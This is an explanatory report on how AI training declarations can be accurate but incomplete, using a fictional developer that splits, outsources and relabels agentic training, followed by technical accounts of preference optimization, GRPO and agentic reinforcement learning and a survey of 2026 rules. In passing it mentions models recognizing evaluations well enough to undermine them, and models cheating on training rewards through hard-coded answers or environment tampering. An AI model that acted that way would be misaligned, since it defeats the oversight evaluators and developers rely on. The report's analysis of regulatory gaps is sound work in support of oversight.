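# How AI training declarations can be accurate but incomplete: splitting, outsourcing and relabeling agentic training

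## What a training declaration covers and what it can leave out

A training declaration is a developer's statement to a regulator, certifier or inspector of how it trained an AI model. It would normally list the training stages, or distinct steps that changed the model, with the data and computing used in each. Declarations would matter most under a tool-only rule, which would allow AI tools but restrict autonomous general agents, meaning systems that pursue goals across many kinds of task with little supervision. No legislature has enacted such a rule. If one did, a developer selling a model as a tool would have to show that nobody had trained it into an agent, and its declaration would be the obvious evidence. A declaration can be true and still omit the training that made the model an agent, for instance because a contractor did that training or because it took place after the developer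 signed.

### Who has proposed tools without agents

The best-known technical case comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace the worst risks of advanced AI to agency, the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals. They argue that almost any goal tends to bring subgoals such as self-preservation and gaining power, because both help achieve it. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities attached. Scientists could use it as a research tool. It could also serve as a guardrail on other companies' agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance were too high. The group offers this research plan to policymakers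 as a direction, without drafting a law.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* comes closer to a rule. Aguirre, a physicist, sees the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and he would bar them until their developers can guarantee that they are secure. He calls AI that lacks this combination Tool AI. His plan would require developers to report the computing they use to a regulator, set hard caps on that computing, and impose strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, meaning largely incapable of independent action.

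A declaration is needed because a developer who claims that a capable, general model is passive has to prove it somehow, and testing the finished model is an unreliable way to do that. Evaluators interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubt that results generalize much beyond the settings they test, and Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models now recognize tests well enough to undermine them. Evaluators can also be short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, against the 20 that a voluntary industry standard describes as often necessary.

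Aguirre adds that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A test covers only the model as it stands on the day, and a short further stage of training may be enough to turn it into an agent. A regulator would therefore want to know about every stage of training, including the small ones.

Training history is also imperfect evidence. Bengio and his co-authors think a model could absorb human goals and ways of thinking just from learning to imitate human text, so a complete record with no agent training in it would not prove that the model is passive. It would still rule out the most direct route to agency, which is much more than a regulator could learn from a few days of testing.

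### How a model becomes an agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that predict the next piece of a text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions. This stage has traditionally used most of the computing, which developers measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. A model's cumulative compute is the total FLOP across all stages that count toward its training. After pre-training, a model can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions.

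Post-training means every training stage after that large initial run. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or use preference optimization, which trains it to favor outputs that people or another model judged better. Some post-training leaves the original weights unchanged and instead trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior when loaded with it. Developers can resume post-training at any time, even a year after the model goes on sale.

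Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model makes attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer in advance. In reasoning reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded for reaching an answer that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for the outcome of many actions in an environment, usually with tools. For example, it might search a company's code for a fault, edit several files and run the tests, and be rewarded only if the tests pass.

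In current practice, an agent is a model plus software that lets it act, observe the result and act again until it finishes a task. Almost any chat model can run in this loop, though often badly, and agentic reinforcement learning is a main way to make one good at it. Agency therefore comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues suggest reducing the risk from agents by limiting what a system knows, which actions it can take or how far ahead it can plan, and a system could rank high on one of these and low on the others. Whoever writes a tool-only rule has to decide which combinations count as an agent, and whoever writes the declaration form has to describe the training that turns a model into one.

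### A fictional developer

Norwell, an invented company, wants to sell a model as a tool under a tool-only rule. It pre-trains the model and then gives it reasoning reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. A contractor it hires uses agentic reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a browser and a command line, and delivers the result as an adapter. After a certifier approves the model, Norwell runs more agentic reinforcement learning on office software. Finally, it lets the model keep learning from live use, with rewards based on customers' completed tasks.

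Suppose the certifier's form covers "training runs that the developer has carried out on the model submitted for certification". Norwell lists the first two stages with the correct figures.

| Training stage | FLOP | Share of total | Declared? | Agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4 × 10²⁵ | 91.5% | Yes | No |
| Reasoning reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4.6% | Yes | No |
| Tool-use reinforcement learning by a contractor, in an adapter | 5 × 10²³ | 1.1% | No | Yes |
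| Reinforcement learning after certification | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2.3% | No | Yes |
| Learning from live use | 2 × 10²³ | 0.5% | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **4.37 × 10²⁵** | **100%** | **96.1% declared** | **3.9% agentic, none of it declared** |

The omitted stages used 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4% of the total, and they include all the agentic training. An inspector who checked the declaration against Norwell's electricity bills or chip records, allowing a 5% margin for error, would see nothing wrong. The reasoning stage alone used more computing than the three omitted stages combined. These numbers are made up and real proportions will vary by company, but the difficulty doesn't depend on the exact split. A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic a stage took, but a regulator enforcing a tool-only rule needs to know what the model learned to do.

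Each omission comes from a different part of the wording. "The developer has carried out" leaves out the contractor, and "the model submitted" arguably leaves out an adapter in a separate file. "Submitted for certification" excludes whatever came later. Learning from live use may not be a "run" in the ordinary sense, since it has no planned start and finish. A form that covered all training by anyone, on any weights that operate in the product, would include the contractor's adapter. Covering the two later stages would require a rule that makes a new declaration compulsory after a specified event, such as a change in the weights.

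### False, incomplete and vague declarations

Norwell's declaration is accurate but incomplete. It would have been false if the company had halved the figure for reasoning reinforcement learning, or had written that nobody had trained the model to use tools. A regulator can deal with false declarations by checking entries against records and punishing lies. Those methods don't work on Norwell's declaration, because both entries are correct and the problem is what the form left out of its scope.

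A third fault arises when the form covers the subject but uses a word that two honest people read differently. For example, a form might have the line "agentic training: yes or no" without defining the term. Norwell's engineers think of an agent as something that chooses its own goals. Because people assigned every task in the contractor's training, the engineers tick "no" in good faith. A competitor with identical training ticks "yes". Defining the term by observable features might make the two answers agree, but heavier penalties would not. The definition could, for example, count as agentic any stage in which the reward depends on the outcome of several actions in an environment.

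The faults can be hard to tell apart. A company's lawyers may choose the narrow reading of a vague word because it is convenient, and a regulator would struggle to distinguish that from an honest reading. An incomplete declaration does not imply bad intent, either. Norwell may have hired the contractor for its expertise and kept training after certification because customers wanted a better product.

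### Avoision

Lawyers have a word for deliberate conduct in this gray area. "Avoision" lies between avoidance, which is lawful, and evasion, which isn't: it defeats a law's purpose without breaking the law. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the idea to the European Union's AI Act and set three conditions. The conduct must

1. comply with the letter of the law;
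2. run contrary to its intent in one way or another;
3. make economic sense, for example by saving compliance costs.

Norwell's declaration meets the first condition because of the form's wording, and the second because a tool-only rule is meant to catch agentic training. The table doesn't show whether it meets the third. This was avoision if certification as a tool spared Norwell an expensive licence and the company arranged its training with that in mind. Without that benefit, the term doesn't apply, even though the declaration is just as incomplete and tells the regulator just as little.

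Yew and colleagues sort avoision into three tiers, by how much of the law the firm still faces. In the first tier, a firm tries to fall outside the law's scope. Their example is seed producers, who turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, and so got similar plants that the rules did not cover. In the second, it fits itself into an exemption, as Japan did when it killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. In the third, it accepts that the law applies but aims for a lighter category. Chrysler, for example, imported a small vehicle as a passenger car, which earned a tax break, and then took out the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under easier environmental rules.

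Norwell's case belongs mostly in the third tier, with "tool" as the lighter category. The order of events is uncomfortably close to that at Chrysler, where the product passed one check and changed afterwards. An argument that learning from live use isn't training would belong in the first tier.

Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, which they attribute to its newness, since firms were still working out their response. The strategies they describe are hypotheses, some based on early observations and many on precedents from other industries. They add that courts had yet to interpret the Act and might make some of the strategies implausible, and that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation. The motive is easier to document. They cite estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some AI systems into compliance and penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of global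 revenue, which together give firms a reason to obey the letter of the law as cheaply as they can. The Norwell example is likewise best read as a test of a form's wording, not as evidence that any real developer has filed such a declaration.

### The rules in late 2026

Nobody has to file a training declaration yet. The United States has no federal AI statute, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report from October 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, finds that the same requirements recur, including writing and publishing a safety framework and assessing risks. These duties concern how a developer handles a model's dangers, and nothing in that account suggests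 that any of the laws has a separate entry for agentic training. The EU comes closer, since Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their "training methodologies and techniques". On any fair reading that includes agentic training, but the annex does not set it apart from other training.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to NPR, the companies pledge to monitor their systems' capabilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions, and work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The pledges NPR reports include no duty to list training stages, though an auditor with wide access might well find a contractor's adapter. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on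 Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation and says other questions in frontier AI governance remain open. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on 4 October, has 120 days to make recommendations and is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

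Of several proposals in Congress that would require some form of disclosure, a bipartisan House bill comes closest to a training declaration. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* lists summaries of training data sources and details of the computing used to build the model among the bill's aims. Norwell could comply by reporting 4.37 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a complete and correct total that would not show what kind of training the computing was used for.

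Other drafts focus on danger and failure. Anthropic's draft bill would have large developers test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would add reports on loss of control over autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under either proposal, a regulator might not learn that a supposed tool was an agent until something went wrong.

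*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), may offer the most useful model for a training declaration, although its proposal concerns a different subject. It would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI systems have taken over the developers' own research, and to file again within four business days of any material change. If the same timetable applied to training stages, Norwell would have to report its reinforcement learning after certification, provided the rule counted new agentic training as material. However, the blueprint would not cover Norwell on the basis of this AI model, because it applies only to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice Norwell's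 total. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP, which Norwell passes on pre-training alone. ARI concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and wants the regulator to eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

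## How preference, reasoning and agentic training work

Knowing the name of a training method is of limited help to a regulator because the methods work in largely the same way. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Preference optimization, reasoning reinforcement learning and agentic reinforcement learning all make some sequences of tokens more probable and others less. They differ in where the sequences come from and how the developer decides which to encourage.

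### Preference optimization

A step of preference optimization can start from existing comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better one. Usually an earlier version of the same model wrote both answers.

Developers used to handle these labels in two stages. They trained a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers that the reward model scored highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning and train on the pairs directly. Their method, known as DPO, minimizes this loss, an error score that the training algorithm tries to reduce:

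$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, gives to answer y after prompt x.
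- π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage began.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model close to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable than the reference model does, and the rejected answer less probable. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and with β = 1 the loss for any pair is about 0.69. If the model later gives the preferred answer twice its reference probability and the rejected answer half, the bracket equals log 4, σ(log 4) is 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.22. The factor that scales the pair's gradient also falls, from 0.5 to 0.2, so training concentrates on the pairs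 that the model still ranks wrongly.

The model generates nothing during DPO training. The algorithm reads pairs from a file and adjusts the weights, without tools or an environment. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarizing text and holding a dialogue, none of which required the model to act on anything. With models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did at least as well as the standard reinforcement learning method.

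### Reasoning reinforcement learning

In reasoning reinforcement learning the model in training writes the attempts itself, often many for each problem. Once a program has scored them, the algorithm makes a policy-gradient update, "policy" being the field's word for the probabilities with which the model picks its next token. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), write the general form of this update as follows, with slightly simpler notation here:

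$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

- J is the quantity that training tries to raise, in effect the average reward.
- ∇_θ is the direction in which to change the weights θ so that the quantity after it rises fastest.
- q is the problem, o is one attempt at it, and |o| is the number of tokens in the attempt.
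- o_t is the token at position t, and o_{<t} is everything in the attempt before it.
- π_θ(o_t | q, o_{<t}) is the probability that the model gives to that token at that point.
- A_t is the advantage, a number for how much better than expected the attempt turned out.
- E is the average over problems and attempts.

A positive advantage makes the tokens of an attempt more probable when the model is next in the same position, a negative one makes them less probable, and zero leaves their probability unchanged. The DeepSeek researchers show that the same expression also describes learning by imitation from good examples, with the advantage fixed at 1, and DPO, with a different coefficient. Much of the variety in post-training comes from what a developer puts in place of A and who wrote o.

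The remaining question is what "expected" means. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

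G is the number of attempts in the group, r_i is the reward for attempt i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Every token in attempt i gets the same advantage, A_i.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at one problem, and two succeed. A checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus group mean (0.5) | Advantage (divided by standard deviation, 0.5) |
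|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The update makes the text of attempts 1 and 3 more probable and the text of attempts 2 and 4 less probable, with equal weight. (Software that divides by G − 1 for the standard deviation would give advantages of ±0.87, with the same effect.) If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each failure's would have been −0.58, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

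When all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the group, and the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator so that it is never zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. Developers therefore have to pick problems that the model gets right some of the time.

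GRPO puts these advantages into an objective that limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Token t of attempt i contributes this amount:

$$s_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i \cdot \min(\rho_{i,t},\ 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i \ge 0 \\ A_i \cdot \max(\rho_{i,t},\ 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here ρ_{i,t} is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it, and ε is a small number the developer chooses. The objective averages s over the tokens in each attempt, then over the attempts in each group and over all problems. With ε at 0.2, once a token from a successful attempt has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Some later work, including *Implicit Hierarchical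 GRPO* (2026), leaves out this penalty.

DeepSeek's first test was on mathematics, using a 7-billion-weight model that had already learned from worked solutions. For each of about 144,000 questions, the model wrote 64 attempts of up to 1,024 tokens. This raised its score on competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### Agentic reinforcement learning

Now suppose the four attempts in the table are attempts to repair a fault in a company's software, each taking forty steps. The developer prepares a sandbox, an isolated computer holding the unrepaired code, and a written description of the problem. The model writes a command, such as one to search the files, reads the output, and continues this way until it submits its changes. A program then runs tests the model has not seen. Attempts 1 and 3 pass and get 1, and attempts 2 and 4 fail and get 0.

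The advantages are again +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the GRPO objective needs no new term. An attempt is now the whole record of the work, from the first command to the last. The update normally skips the text that the sandbox returned, since the model didn't generate it. The formula Xiaomi gives for its models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) includes a token-level mask that can exclude such text. All forty of the model's steps in attempt 1 get +1, including any wasted ones, because a single reward at the end doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Over many tasks, wasted steps appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so their positive and negative updates roughly cancel.

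The attempts grow longer and take more effort to score. Each step of MiMo-V2.6's training uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 attempts in all. The attempts average between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, more than a hundred times the token limit in DeepSeek's 2024 experiment.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), scored its Beam model during training. The company used the same GRPO-style update to train Beam on mathematics, competitive programming, software engineering, command-line work and web search. For mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a marked box and a program compares it with the known answer. For software engineering, the system copies the model's submitted changes to a separate environment and runs the tests there, so that the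 model cannot earn the reward by tampering with the machine it worked on. If the tests pass, another model checks the changes for cheating, such as hard-coded answers, and a cheating attempt gets the same reward as a failure of equal length.

The rewards also arrive much later than in a mathematics-only run. Across Beam's whole training mixture, the median attempt took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took over an hour. In about one training step in five, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. Reflection kept updating the weights while slow attempts were still running, so one attempt could contain text from several versions of the model.

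Reasoning and agentic training can alternate within a single run. Beam trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming from 26% to 52% of the way through its run, then only on software engineering until 65%. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each group of skills held up while the model trained on the other. The model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, also rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the run, before the developers had added any browsing tasks. The rise can't be credited to the mathematics phase alone, because the software engineering phase took place in the same interval. A declaration that lists training tasks is therefore an uncertain guide to what the model can do afterwards, since a model may improve at an agentic task it wasn't trained on.

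A declaration that listed only GRPO, one run and a FLOP total would fit all of Beam's phases. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know the tasks, the environment the model acted in, and what produced the reward.

### The three methods compared

The table gives the typical case for each method, with DPO standing for preference optimization.

| | Preference optimization (DPO) | Reasoning reinforcement learning | Agentic reinforcement learning |
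|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the data | Usually an earlier version of the model writes the answers; people or another model label them | The model in training writes the attempts | The model in training writes the actions; an environment supplies the replies |
| Number of model turns | Usually one | One | Many, often dozens |
| Do actions change an external state? | No | No | Yes, such as files or databases, normally in a sandbox |
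| Tool access | None | Usually none | Yes |
| When the reward arrives | No reward during training; the labels already exist | After the final answer | Usually after the last action, minutes or hours later |

The row on who produces the data reflects a technical difference. DPO trains the model on text it wrote before the stage began, while reinforcement learning trains it on text it writes during the stage. *DeepSeekMath* tests the effect of this difference by running one simple method, training only on correct answers, both ways. The two versions did about equally well early on, but the one that kept sampling from the current model did clearly better later, when that model no longer resembled its starting point. The difference matters to a regulator because reinforcement learning needs machinery that DPO doesn't. Agentic training needs the most, because the developer also has to build and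 run thousands of environments.

The labels in the other rows are less firm, and developers can reasonably disagree about them. *AgentMath* uses GRPO to train a model on mathematics with tools, which combines the subject matter of reasoning training with the tool access of agentic training. *PivotRL* (2026) trains models for agentic tasks but scores individual turns instead of waiting until the end of the task to give a reward.

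### How developers combine the stages

Recent model reports describe longer training sequences than the pre-training and post-training of a few years ago. Many developers now add mid-training between the two, using more specialized data. *MiMo-V2.6* describes Xiaomi's sequence as pre-training, mid-training, a short period of learning from examples, and one large reinforcement learning run covering coding, general office-type workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity. The mid-training data includes realistic agent trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions and their results. The model learns from these by imitation, without rewards. A form that covered only agentic reinforcement learning would miss them, although Xiaomi says the stage is meant to develop the model's agentic abilities.

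Other developers split the reinforcement learning and join the results afterwards. Reflection trained one version of Beam as an agent and another for safe and helpful behavior, then trained a single model to reproduce the strengths of both. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes training specialist models for separate domains and merging them into a general one. Nvidia used the method from *PivotRL* for the agentic environments in Nemotron-3-Super's post-training, and used other reinforcement learning environments for reasoning and chat.

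A developer can also start from someone else's finished model. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, started with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes further training in stages, ending with reinforcement learning on complete research tasks in which the model uses tools. A technical team of at most about three dozen people did the work, with no more than 368 GPUs (the chips used for AI training) available at any one time. *Thomson* estimates that the final three-week run cost under $450,000. Development as a whole cost about $40 million, most of it for reusable research and infrastructure. Even so, the final run cost little enough that a regulator could not assume that only the largest AI companies can add agentic training to a capable model.

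### The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning

Until about 2023, AI companies improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies then began putting pre-trained models through large amounts of reinforcement learning. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that among the makers of reasoning models only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods and compute allocation. An estimate from early 2025 put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 model at roughly 20% of the compute for pre-training, which was high for the period. In mid-2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, still described spending on reinforcement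 learning as generally small compared with spending on pre-training.

By 2026 some developers were using more compute for post-training than for pre-training. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the coding software company Cursor says that it scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pre-trained model as before, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model had. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of compute went into "additional training and RL", but that figure includes other training on top of an open base model, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower by an unknown amount.

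According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, and the main reinforcement learning run took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs of the same type. The reinforcement learning run therefore used at least 1.7 times as much GPU time as pre-training. This comparison leaves out mid-training and the separate safety training.

An hour of chip time yields fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because much of the work is generating text, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. Beam's pre-training ran at 21%. If its reinforcement learning fell anywhere in Epoch's range, it used between 0.4 and 1.6 times the FLOP of pre-training, or roughly 30% to 60% of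 the two stages' total. Reinforcement learning could therefore be the larger stage if the declaration counts chip time and the smaller one if it counts FLOP.

How much computation reinforcement learning uses depends on which operations count. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the common rule of thumb that a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token and about 6N to train on it. By that rule, a quarter of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts. Their share of the cost can be larger. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, and *MiMo-V2.6* attributes 43.8% of that to generating attempts, 43.5% to training on them and 12.7% to grading. A declaration that counted only the weight updates would cover less than half of that spending. Erben and colleagues recommend counting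 all computation that directly contributes to weight updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. This plausibly includes generating the attempts, since the model learns from them, but a developer could dispute whether grading counts.

It is hard to say whether reinforcement learning's share will keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of a fixed budget to spend on it grows from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. These are tiny research models (Beam has 501 billion weights), so the direction of the trend is more informative than the percentages. Epoch AI has itself called the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin, and companies may well publish their share mainly when it is impressive.

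In the Norwell example, the reinforcement learning stages add up to about 8.5% of total compute, a proportion closer to the practice of early 2025 than to Beam's. If a developer left a run as large as Beam's out of its declaration, an inspector with access to chip records would probably notice. But a run like the one at Thomson Reuters, which cost less than a fifth of what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning alone, could easily fall within the margin of error around a large pre-training run.

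## Describing agentic training under another name

Norwell's declaration left out the contractor's stage. If the form had covered that stage but asked only for the method's name, the contractor could have taught the same browser skills through preference optimization or through reasoning reinforcement learning with tools, and Norwell could have truthfully entered either name. Published research contains cases similar to both. It also contains a harder case, in which the model never acts as an agent during training but still learns skills that an agent needs.

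### Preference optimization on whole episodes

DPO normally compares one answer with another, but nothing in its loss requires the compared items to be answers. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, compare whole episodes, meaning complete records of an agent's attempt at a task. They call the method exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). It needs the probability that the model would produce a given episode, which is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

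$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1})$$

- e is the episode and u is the task instruction.
- a_j is the model's action at step j, and o_j is the environment's reply.
- n is the number of actions.

DPO then uses this product wherever it would have used the probability of an answer.

ETO starts from a small chat model that has learned to imitate expert episodes. The model attempts each training task once, in a simulated online shop, science laboratory or household. If its attempt scores differently from the expert's, the two episodes form a pair for DPO training. The expert episodes average between 4.9 and 14.4 turns, depending on the environment. The scores below are average rewards out of 100. In the last two columns, the test tasks differ from those in training.

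| Training | Shop | Laboratory | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 17.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Imitation of experts | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, then ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement, and ETO adds another 4 to 12 points. PPO, which a regulator would recognize as reinforcement learning, produced a worse agent than ETO in all three environments. A rule that applied only to training labeled as reinforcement learning would have covered the PPO agent but not the stronger ETO agent.

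*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to book restaurant tables on the live OpenTable website, a task that took 13.9 steps on average. A search procedure tried several actions on each web page, and DPO trained the model on pairs of actions in which one had led to better results than the other. Training on 600 successful attempts first raised the success rate, as judged by a separate vision model, from 18.6% to 67.2%, and DPO then raised it to 81.7%.

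Putta and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, this kind of preference optimization has the same best solution as reinforcement learning:

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(h,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

- π* is the best policy, and π_ref and β have the same meaning as in DPO's loss.
- h is the agent's history so far, and a is a possible next action.
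- Q(h, a) is the expected success from taking that action.

If β is 1, and one action has a 90% chance of leading to success and another has a 10% chance, the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's becomes about 2.2 times what it was in the reference model. The result is exact only if the preferences reflect the true Q, which the researchers could only estimate.

A developer using either method could honestly write "preference optimization", but it is less clear whether the developer could also deny using reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues describe their loss as a reformulation of the reinforcement learning objective that avoids reinforcement learning optimization, whereas Putta and colleagues call DPO an offline form of reinforcement learning. Both descriptions are honest, but the two groups would give different answers on a form with a box for "agentic reinforcement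 learning".

### Reasoning training with a search engine or code interpreter

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a model questions and lets it search a copy of Wikipedia while it reasons. When the model writes a query, the system pauses it, inserts the top three passages and lets it continue, up to a set number of searches. The model is rewarded only when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. A 7-billion-weight model trained this way scored an average of 0.431 over seven sets of questions, against 0.276 for the same kind of reinforcement learning without search. Part of that gap comes from having a search engine during the test. But the model also searched more often as training went on, which suggests that it was learning when to use the tool.

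*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a code interpreter in the same way. Its 32-billion-weight model solves mathematics problems and can run code partway through its reasoning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. On a 2024 high-school competition, the original model scored 26.7%, and text-only reinforcement learning raised that to 40.0%. Training the original model on worked examples that included code raised its score to 40.9%, and adding reinforcement learning with the interpreter raised it to 67.0%. By the end of training, nearly 98% of the model's answers contained code. The model had also begun to correct its own code after reading error messages, although the training did not specifically reward this.

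Both cases count as reasoning reinforcement learning, because the model is rewarded for a checkable answer, and as agentic reinforcement learning, because it takes a series of actions with tools to reach that answer. Jin and colleagues present their method as an extension of DeepSeek's reasoning training, and *ReSearch* (2025) applies GRPO to much the same task and describes this as reasoning with search. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) refers in its title to models trained this way as agents.

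A single run can also mix the two kinds of task. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on tool-use tasks together with 4,000 search or mathematics problems. The tool-use tasks ran in a simulated environment and the reasoning problems in a real Python environment, so a form that covered only real tools would include the reasoning problems but miss the tool-use tasks.

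### Software repair in a single turn

The previous section's example of agentic training was a model that repairs software over forty steps and earns a reward if the tests pass. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same task and reward without the forty steps. Its system first picks out the files that probably contain the fault and puts them in the prompt. The model then writes its reasoning and one proposed change. A sandbox applies the change and runs the tests, without showing the model the result.

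On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the 72-billion-parameter model fixed 48.0% when it generated one candidate repair and one test per bug, and 60.4% when it generated 40 of each. After brief further training to imitate 5,016 recorded agent episodes, it fixed 48.6% when working autonomously as an agent over many turns.

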